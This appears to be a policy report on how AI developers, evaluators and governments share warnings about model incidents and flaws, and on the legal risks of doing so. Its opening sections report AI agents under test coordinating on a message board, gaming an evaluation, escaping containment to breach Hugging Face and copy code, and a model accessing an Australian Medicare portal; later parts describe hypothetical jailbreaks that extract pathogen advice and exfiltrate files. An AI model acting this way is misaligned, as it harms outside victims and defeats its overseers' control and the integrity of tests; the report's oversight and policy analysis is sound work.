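| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes Artifactory offline and reports a flaw to its maker, JFrog |
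| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents get back onto the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
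| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

#### Warnings inside OpenAI

The first failure to share information was within OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

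OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw within a day or so of finding the damage. Security teams routinely report software flaws. The more important news was that agents were working together to escape, but OpenAI had no equally quick way to tell the people who could have stopped the tests.

A warning might also have helped Hugging Face before July. On 26 May, agents on an unrelated task found six Hugging Face access tokens, which work much like passwords, exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, but that breach also began with exposed Hugging Face credentials, 14 of them. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the May activity at the time. If someone did, a warning could have prompted Hugging Face to look for other exposed credentials.

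#### Detection and attribution

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It cut off access on 13 July, according to the company's timeline as relayed by the blogger Dubach. Three days later it published a notice and said it had informed law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it.

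OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from its own network, which the agents had turned to after Hugging Face. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to get exposed credentials replaced, then concluded that its own agents were probably behind the intrusion. Hugging Face's notice had been public for four days by then, which probably made the connection easier to see. A victim that kept quiet to protect its reputation might have waited much longer to learn who was responsible.

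The delay mattered because only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. The agents had copied four private code repositories and obtained production credentials. Until 20 July, Hugging Face had to plan for an unknown attacker who might return. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

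The companies' early accounts needed corrections. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that corrections are not a failure if companies date them and make them openly. A company that waits until it is certain will usually fail to warn victims when they most need it.

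#### The August reports

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents were so persistent. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the right flag by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra effort did not raise their scores.

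METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that some 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Early coverage had put more weight on the answers. Fortune (2026), for example, said the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for help in passing the test. Hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to work out how they will be graded.

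OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its key findings, and METR and Redwood to examine the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood must have had many of the agents' messages and records of their actions to reach their conclusions. It is unclear whether they chose those records themselves or could see everything OpenAI had. This matters more because OpenAI reportedly changed the tone and emphasis of their report.

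OpenAI was still reviewing internally how it responds when its models misbehave. The outsiders' main task therefore did not cover why the earlier warnings did not stop the tests, which might be the question Hugging Face most wants answered.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model in training gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was not informed until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

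| Stage | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery | 44 days | 74 days |
| From OpenAI's discovery to the government's | 10 days | 40 days |

Most of the delay therefore came before OpenAI knew. A better channel to the Australian government would not have shortened that part, but better monitoring of training might have.

The second delay is harder to excuse. Even a tentative warning would have let officials preserve their access records and look for damage, though OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened, and a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of its own alert. The Hugging Face breach was larger and already public, whereas the Australian government apparently did not know it had anything to investigate.

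None of the four channels suited this warning. The Forum's exchange is for developers, and the other three are American. Australia's April memorandum on AI risks was with Anthropic, not OpenAI. But OpenAI could have contacted the owner of a government website without a special channel. It only needed a rule that staff notify the owner of any outside system a model enters, within a fixed number of days, even if the investigation is unfinished.

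### What governments hold back

Intelligence agencies cannot always warn a company without exposing their sources, and security clearances help only the few employees who hold them.

Mitch and colleagues recommend "tearlines", declassified summaries that leave out how an agency got its information. They describe how one might work during a phishing campaign, in which attackers send deceptive emails to AI companies' staff:

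1. Intelligence agencies write a tearline with signs of the campaign and send it to a lead federal agency.
2. The lead agency passes it to the companies' security teams.
3. The teams search their systems and report what they find, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and sends them back to the intelligence agencies.
5. Companies that found signs of the attack get more detail.

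Reports of finding nothing help the agencies see which companies the attackers have left alone. Without them, the agencies couldn't tell whether a company was safe or nobody had looked.

A tearline leaves out the evidence behind the warning. A security team may learn which email addresses to block but not whether the sender is a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, which could greatly change the right response. One person the RAND team interviewed said the government shares too much technical detail that companies can get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security.

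The RAND team wants government and companies to begin by discussing what companies need. It proposes a single agency as the companies' main contact. CAISI is one candidate, but CISA or the NSA may be better suited to handling intelligence. The team also proposes reviewing how highly US intelligence agencies rank threats to AI companies when they decide what to collect. These steps could produce more warnings than a small security team can read, and the RAND team cautions that excess information can crowd out important warnings.

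Governments may also keep quiet about what a new model can do. CSET notes that officials might want some ambiguity while they prepare a response, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

### What companies hold back

CSET expects companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities, which could help competitors, and harmful incidents, which could hurt their reputations. Companies also worry about what an agency will do with the information. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* reports that the Treasury has promised banks to keep their security scan results private and away from regulators. Gold Eagle, however, exists to share findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the biggest risk was sharing sensitive flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to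 that data".

The government has said little about how it will protect companies that report flaws voluntarily, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A 2015 law protects some sharing of threat information, but companies cannot be sure that it covers everything they might send to Gold Eagle.

Removing names makes reporting less risky but makes the reports harder to use. CISA accepts anonymous reports of flaws, but its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* warns that anonymity limits how far the reporter can take part in discussing the case. An engineer who cannot reproduce a flaw may then have nobody to ask. It is also hard to tell whether several anonymous incident reports describe the same event. Because so few companies build frontier models, the details of a report may identify the developer anyway.

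Customer privacy also limits what companies share. The clearest evidence of a new jailbreak may be a real user's conversation, which a company has good reason not to pass to rivals or the government. It could write an artificial example instead, as Anthropic did when it tested its nuclear classifier. The example would show other developers how the jailbreak works, but it could leave out account details that might link the user to attacks elsewhere.

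### Findings that would help an attacker

A collection of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for spies and criminals. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's financial crimes unit took some systems offline in late November 2026 after an intruder got in, and that the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches. No public report connects these breaches with Gold Eagle. But the Treasury manages Gold Eagle, so a company deciding whether to report an unrepaired flaw could reasonably ask where the agencies will store the report and who can read it.

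Security researchers usually deal with this danger by delaying publication. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the aim is for the agency, the software's maker and the person who found the flaw to publish at the same time, so that users get clear information they can act on. Until then, users don't know they are exposed and can't take precautions, such as disconnecting the affected machine.

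Delaying disclosure of a flaw works best when nobody else is likely to find it. Others become more likely to find it as more people run capable models on the same code, so a waiting period that was safe a few years ago may now be too long. Timing disclosure is even harder for jailbreaks, because a developer may never be sure that it has fixed one completely. If it waits until it is sure, independent researchers may never see the evidence.

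### Foreign partners

Governments share general advice across borders more easily than specific warnings. In July 2026 the NSA (2026) and CISA joined Japanese and Dutch agencies in publishing guidance on how organisations should work with security researchers. The guidance is public and reveals no secret source or unfixed flaw. A warning about a particular attack on an AI company might reveal both, and the risk of a leak grows with each government that receives it.

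Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to protect American systems, but many of its repairs will also help other countries because they use the same open-source software. A British hospital can install a repair on the day the software's maker publishes it. By then, American agencies and companies that took part in the work may have known about the flaw for weeks and had time to protect themselves.

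## What legal risks does cooperation carry, and what protection is there?

Companies and researchers who share information about a flaw can face lawsuits, investigations and, occasionally, criminal charges. In a hypothetical case, a university researcher in California finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of a company's AI agent. It lets her obtain advice on a dangerous pathogen and make the agent send a user's private files to a stranger. She tells the developer, which tells CAISI and a competitor whose model may have the same weakness.

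Most of the applicable law is older than AI models. The table separates what US statutes and courts have settled from what still depends on lawyers' opinions.

| Step | Settled | Open |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher attacks the model | Misusing access that she is allowed to have is not, by itself, federal hacking | Whether tricking a model with words can count as unauthorised access |
| The developer receives her report | A court can order the company to hand it over | How much one report proves about reasonable care |
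| The developer tells CAISI | An official who leaks a trade secret commits a crime | Whether a jailbreak is the kind of information that the 2015 information-sharing law protects |
| The developer tells a competitor | Rivals cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition is unsafe | How authorities would treat a joint delay to a dangerous model |
| A test harms an outsider | The developer cannot authorise entry to someone else's computers | Whether a company that knows its agents escape is acting intentionally |

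### The researcher attacks the model

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Victims can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for a bad purpose.

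The researcher has a paid account, so asking for pathogen advice is probably not hacking, even if the company's terms forbid it. Taking files is riskier, and taking a stranger's files is much closer to what Congress meant to punish. She can prove the flaw without touching anyone else's data by setting up two accounts and using one to take files from the other.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as testing that aims to find or fix a flaw and is designed to avoid harm. The department can change this policy, which doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. The policy also covers only security flaws. A prosecutor would probably count the file theft as a security flaw, but might not count the pathogen advice as one.

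Copyright law adds a smaller risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 renewed one for security research but refused a new one for research into bias and other harmful output from AI models. The Copyright Office thought that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts and less from copyright law. A clever prompt may not break a copyright lock, but a court could disagree.

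The most likely penalty for most researchers is losing their account. Unlike CAISI's staff, independent researchers have no waiver of the developers' terms of service.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, although the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at creating one. Portugal adopted such a defence that month. To qualify, researchers must promptly report what they find, do no more than necessary, and delete any data soon after the flaw is fixed.

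### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a legal or contractual promise that specified conduct will not be punished. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI developers offer two kinds. The legal one would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules. The technical one would be a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to let someone independent review a suspension. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

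Many technology companies already promise not to take legal action against researchers who look for ordinary software flaws in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard version of this promise for AI research that companies can adopt. It's unclear how many frontier developers have adopted it.

A developer's promise that covers only "security vulnerabilities" might protect the researcher when she reports the file theft but not when she reports the pathogen advice, though she used the same words for both. The developer can also promise only on its own behalf, so it cannot waive the rights of a customer whose files she took or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

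### The developer receives the report

Once a developer has read a researcher's report of a flaw, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Suppose the report arrives on 3 November, the company gives it low priority, and in January a thief uses the attack it describes to steal a customer's files. The customer can then show that the company had known of the danger for two months. In many states, proof that a company consciously disregarded a danger can also allow punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss.

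The customer's lawyers can demand the report, and the company generally cannot withhold it as confidential, though a judge can restrict who sees it. Sending the report through the company's lawyers gives only limited protection. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. Lawyers had overseen the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. A company that shares legally privileged advice with a competitor usually loses the privilege.

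Under the federal rules of evidence, if a company fixes a flaw after someone is hurt, the victim cannot use the fix to prove negligence. The rule exists so that companies won't hesitate to make repairs, but it doesn't cover a report that prompted the repair.

Cooperation can also change what counts as reasonable care. If five developers share a test for a security weakness and a sixth never runs it, someone harmed as a result can cite the other five developers' use of the test as evidence that the sixth was careless. Common practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), coal barges were lost in a storm while under tow, and an appeals court held the tugs' owner responsible for not providing working radios, although most tugs had none. An AI developer therefore can't assume it is safe from liability just because its rivals skip the same precautions.

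### The FTC investigation

Regulators can demand the same documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry began in the summer. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, a day after the confirmation, the commission had not said whether it had found any violation.

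On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. A person familiar with the matter said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The same person said the FTC planned to make senior executives testify and would later send demands to third-party AI organisations.

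*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names the evaluator METR alongside two developers, but it is unclear whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or only wants its records. Either possibility matters to evaluators, because a non-disclosure agreement does not exempt them from a valid federal demand. A developer that lets outsiders read its incident files has to expect that a regulator may later obtain the outsiders' notes, though federal law exempts documents obtained in this way from freedom-of-information requests.

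The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents are liable for the harm the agents do, and that the commission's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers (CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*). Ferguson has the power to bring cases, but no court has yet ruled on his views.

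Public promises also carry a legal risk. The FTC has long treated a company's broken promises about privacy and security as deception. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the agency can enforce commitments like those in the White House accord on the same basis. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, so FTC enforcement would be a real change. His argument is strongest for specific promises. A company that promised to hire an outside auditor and didn't would be an easier target than one whose internal controls turned out to be weak.

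### The developer tells CAISI

When the developer sends the report to CAISI, it becomes a government record, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside sources. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. A report on an unrepaired flaw should qualify easily if CAISI makes that promise.

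CAISI's own test results are less protected from disclosure, because the agency produced them rather than obtaining them from the company. The agency could still withhold the parts that reveal what the company supplied.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. The company cannot sue under the Act. The Act also does not forbid disclosures that another law permits, so it would probably not stop CAISI from passing the report to the NSA.

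A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, gives more protection. The law governing these agreements bars the federal laboratory from disclosing its partner's confidential information. The laboratory can also keep results of the joint work, including test results, confidential for up to five years if they would have been protected coming from the partner. CAISI describes its agreements with developers as memoranda of understanding, and the published summaries do not show whether any of them also count as CRADAs. A developer would want written confirmation that its agreement is a CRADA before sharing anything valuable.

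None of these laws affects the copy in the developer's own files, so the customer whose files the thief stole can still demand that copy.

UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The department can refuse to release information that a company gave it in confidence. It can also withhold information whose release would harm commercial interests, but it must first weigh that harm against the public interest.

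### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives the broadest protection for cooperation. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of security flaws and ways of exploiting them, and "defensive measures" against them. When a company shares this information for a cybersecurity purpose and follows the Act's rules:

- nobody can sue it for the act of sharing or receiving the information;
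- exchanging the information with a competitor does not break federal competition law;
- giving it to the government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection;
- agencies cannot release it under freedom-of-information law;
- regulators cannot use it to punish the company's lawful activities.

The company first has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to get the protection against lawsuits when it shares information with the federal government. The developer in the example might therefore lose that protection by emailing CAISI directly, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

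The Act protects sharing but does not change liability for the flaw itself. The customer could still sue the developer for failing to protect the files, though not for warning CAISI.

#### Whether model weaknesses fit

Congress defined a security flaw as something that could help an attacker defeat a security control, and a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. Those definitions fit some weaknesses in AI models much better than others. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the text. Courts have not tested it on AI models.

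| What the developer shares | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Words that make an agent send out private files | Yes, because the attack defeats a control on confidential data |
| Signs that someone is trying to steal model weights | Yes, for the same reason |
| A backdoor planted in training data | Probably, because it undermines the integrity of a system |
| Words that get pathogen advice from a model | Doubtful, because no computer or data need come to harm |
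| A test showing that a model is good at hacking | Doubtful, because it describes an ability and not a flaw or an attack |

The Act also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and a court might put a customer's request for pathogen advice in that category. So the Act might not protect the developer when it passes on the pathogen half of the researcher's report, though it would probably cover the other half. A cautious lawyer would send the pathogen half separately, under its own confidentiality agreement.

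#### Whether it is in force

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026 and later, in a stopgap spending law, to 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the Act was still in force on 23 November and would expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it again, which would be its third lapse.

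Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it lapses, which limits the damage. Companies can still legally share information during a lapse, but they do so without the Act's protections. This matters particularly for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Industry associations told House leaders in July that, according to the administration, the programme depends on those protections.

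MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that thirty-five business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill, which would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Defining AI would not by itself bring jailbreaks under the Act; Congress would probably have to widen the definition of a security control to include safeguards against harmful answers.

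### The developer tells a competitor

Competition law forbids rivals to agree on matters they ought to decide separately, such as prices. Sharing the researcher's words and a filter that blocks them is usually safe, because each company still decides for itself how to respond and when to release its models. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and the 2015 Act exempted it.

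Suppose the developer adds that it will hold back its next model until March if the competitor does the same. This is an agreement to limit what customers can buy, and the 2015 Act does not protect it. The Act expressly excludes exchanges about prices, customer lists or "future competitive planning". A warning about a dangerous capability can count as such planning if it includes a launch date.

Good motives are not a defence to a US antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court held that rivals may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Encouragement from officials doesn't give companies immunity either, unless a statute grants it.

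European authorities make a similar distinction. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted some of the companies' technical cooperation, such as a standard shape for a filler pipe. The case shows that the same working group can cooperate lawfully on some matters and unlawfully on others. The parallel isn't exact, since those companies agreed to be less careful and a pause would be meant to make AI developers more careful.

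The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less guidance on US antitrust law. Early in 2026 they asked for comments on what should replace the guidelines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. It is unclear how the agencies would treat an agreement between companies to slow down. The only hint from FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson is a warning against listening solely to established companies about how they would like to be regulated.

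Companies have two safer routes. First, a company can delay its own model and say why, and a rival that independently decides to do the same has made no agreement. Second, the government can sponsor a joint plan. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence under competition law if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Before approval, the attorney general must find that a less restrictive plan would not work. This process would involve officials and take time, so it suits a planned pause better than an emergency.

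### When an authorised test harms someone else

Suppose the competitor hires an outside evaluator to try the attack on its own agent, and the agent escapes the test and copies records from a hospital. The competitor authorised the test, but it could not authorise entry to the hospital's computers. Similar accidents happened in tests of several companies' models in 2026.

A hacking charge would be difficult because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the competitor or the evaluator told the agent to enter the hospital. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, says he would not look to the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for such cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks there is room to argue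 otherwise, because after several escapes a company can no longer say it did not know its agents could do this.

Kajunju is right that repeated incidents change what a company knows, but knowing that an accident is possible is different from intending it. His point is stronger in a civil claim for negligence, where the hospital would need to show only that the escape was foreseeable and the precautions were poor. The earlier incidents are good evidence that it was foreseeable. To show that the precautions were poor, the hospital would want to know who checked that the test environment was closed and whether anyone was watching.

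The hospital could sue both the competitor and the evaluator. A contract between those two can settle which of them finally pays, but it can't take away the hospital's claim. A promise to cover a developer's losses could bankrupt a small non-profit evaluator. It would be fairer for each side to pay for failures in the part of the test it controls.

If CAISI had run the test, the hospital could sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act for the negligence of CAISI's employees. But the government has a defence if the harm came from a policy judgement, and the Act doesn't cover injuries suffered abroad, so a foreign hospital might have no claim.

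### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither gives participants much protection from lawsuits.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (signed text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. Developers don't have to hire these auditors. An auditor may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

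Under the law, if someone sues claiming that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore show the audit to a jury, but the jury can still find the developer negligent. Many courts would probably have admitted the evidence even without this rule. Also under the law, failing to meet one of these standards does not on its own make anyone liable.

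An earlier draft might have given developers much more protection. *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, describes a legal presumption that could have protected them when someone sued over a certified model. The signed law contains no such presumption.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must refuse work if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not audit systems they helped to build. They also may not retaliate against employees who report them.

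The main legal effect of an audit on a developer may be to create more evidence against it. The audit report has to suggest suitable remedies for each deficiency and disclose any important gaps in the auditor's access, and the auditor has to keep it for at least ten years. The report can help a careful company show that it fixed the deficiencies, but it is equally useful to someone suing a company that left them unfixed.

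Neither law would help the researcher, because she is not auditing compliance with state law and neither law protects her from a hacking claim or a suspended account.

### Whether cooperation should bring protection from lawsuits

Companies argue that they will look for and share fewer flaws if every report can become evidence against them. Critics reply that companies are careful because they may have to pay for harm they cause. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on what the law protects.

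Suppose a weakness has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Looking for it costs $1 million. Repairing it costs another $4 million and cuts the chance of harm to 0.5%, which leaves $1 million of expected harm. The table gives the company's expected cost under three simplified rules.

| Rule | Don't look | Look and repair | Look, share the report, don't repair |
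|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for harm whether or not it knew | $10 million | $6 million | $11 million |
| It pays only if it knew | $0 | $6 million | $11 million |
| It pays nothing once it has shared a report | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million |

Looking for problems and repairing them is a company's least expensive option only under the first rule. The second rule rewards ignorance, and it is the one companies have in mind when they ask for protection. Under the third, a company can save money by sharing a report instead of fixing the problem. In practice, companies also care about their reputations. Negligence law falls between the first two rules, because courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew.

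The figures support protecting companies for sharing information while leaving them liable for the harm, which is roughly what the 2015 Act does. It would be reasonable to extend that protection to information about model safeguards, so that it covers the part of the researcher's report about pathogens as well as the part about file theft. Blanket immunity for companies that pass an audit is much harder to justify, because an auditor with a week's access can miss a lot.

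The case for keeping safety reports out of court altogether is less clear. Doing so would remove one reason companies have for not looking for flaws, but a hospital or customer harmed by a private model may have no other way to prove what went wrong inside it. American aviation uses a compromise in which pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. An AI law could similarly keep a report out of evidence if the company repaired the flaw within a fixed period, and let the victim use it if the company did nothing.

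## Why do companies take part, and how does voluntary cooperation compare with compulsion?

No US federal law requires developers to submit models for testing, and sharing information about a flaw carries legal risks. By May 2026, five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had nonetheless agreed to let CAISI test their models. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the developers can withdraw at any time and that CAISI has no power to block a release. Companies have commercial reasons to take part, but in 2026 the US government also showed how much pressure it can put on a developer even without a testing requirement.

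### What companies gain and what they pay

Companies most readily mention expertise as a benefit of taking part. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not carry out tests tied to national security on their own. This is believable, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. She added that Microsoft would use what it learned when designing and testing its products.

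A government test also gives a company credibility. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that CAISI's researchers had tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Customers will give CAISI's judgment more weight than Anthropic's own. But CAISI stopped publishing its results the same month, so the public knows its judgment only from Anthropic's account.

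Good relations with the government can be worth a lot of money. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts. The company was also preparing to go public after a May funding round valued it at $965 billion, and investors may hesitate to buy shares in a company that is fighting the government.

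Companies that cooperate early can also influence later rules. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic hopes this work will become the basis for industry-wide rules. The four criteria are sensible, but the companies that write the scale will know in advance how their own weaknesses are likely to score, and developers outside the group will have to accept the result.

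Companies that cooperate give up staff time and computing power that they could otherwise use to improve their products. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work beside government testers, set up teams for research that the government wants, and provide "a significant compute allocation". Fixing weaknesses can also make a model less useful. After researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did.

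Testing can also delay a launch, let details of an unreleased model leak, and create documents that a court or regulator may later demand. A month's delay matters little if every leading developer waits, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to a rival.

### A hypothetical with two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to join a testing programme. The numbers here are invented and could be in tens of millions of dollars. Testing is worth 3 to each developer that joins. Joining costs 2 if both join and 4 if only one does, because a lone participant loses business to its rival. Staying out yields 0.

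If both join, each gains 3 − 2 = 1. A developer that joins alone gets 3 − 4 = −1. The table gives A's result, and B's is the same with the names reversed.

| A's choice | If B joins | If B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Join | 1 | −1 |
| Join, with an extra benefit of 2 for every participant | 3 | 1 |

Without the extra benefit, the developers can settle into either of two stable outcomes. If both have joined, neither wants to leave, because leaving would reduce its gain from 1 to 0. If both have stayed out, neither wants to join, because joining alone would mean a loss of 1. Both would be better off if both joined, but A may not know whether B will join. If A puts the chance that B will join at *p*, A's average gain from joining is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so A should join only if it thinks B is more likely than not to join.

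Now suppose the government gives every participant a benefit worth 2, such as free expert help. A then gains 3 by joining if B joins and 1 if B stays out, compared with 0 if A stays out. Joining is A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so neither has to guess what the other will do. Any benefit above 1 would have this effect, and so would a fine above 1 for staying out. The government has to pay for the benefit, whereas a fine costs it little.

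The government could spend less by promising the 2 only to a developer that ends up joining alone. Joining would then be worth 1 whatever the rival did, so both would join and the government would pay nothing. An agreement that takes effect only when the main rivals have signed works in a similar way, because the first to sign loses nothing while it waits.

The example leaves out the public. It gives the outcome where neither developer joins a value of 0, although an untested model could badly hurt people who have no say in the decision. It also treats testing as worth the same to every developer. A developer that suspects its safeguards are poor has more to fear from a test, so the companies that most need testing may be the last to volunteer. Real companies can also join half-heartedly, for instance by signing an agreement and then handing over each model only a few days before launch.

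The example is too pessimistic because it leaves out three things. Developers release models repeatedly, so A can cooperate now and stop later if B does not follow. A company that stays out when all its rivals have joined may lose customers' trust. A government might also impose something worse on both.

### The talk of mandatory review in spring 2026

Such a threat existed for a few weeks in 2026. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April, the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, the administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

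The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which future models would be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. The Miami Herald cites a Politico report that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models.

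The Next Web argues that the voluntary agreements were partly a way to show cooperation "before cooperation becomes compulsion". The timing fits, but it is weak evidence because companies and officials were all reacting to Mythos. The companies might have wanted help with such models even if nobody had mentioned a mandatory review.

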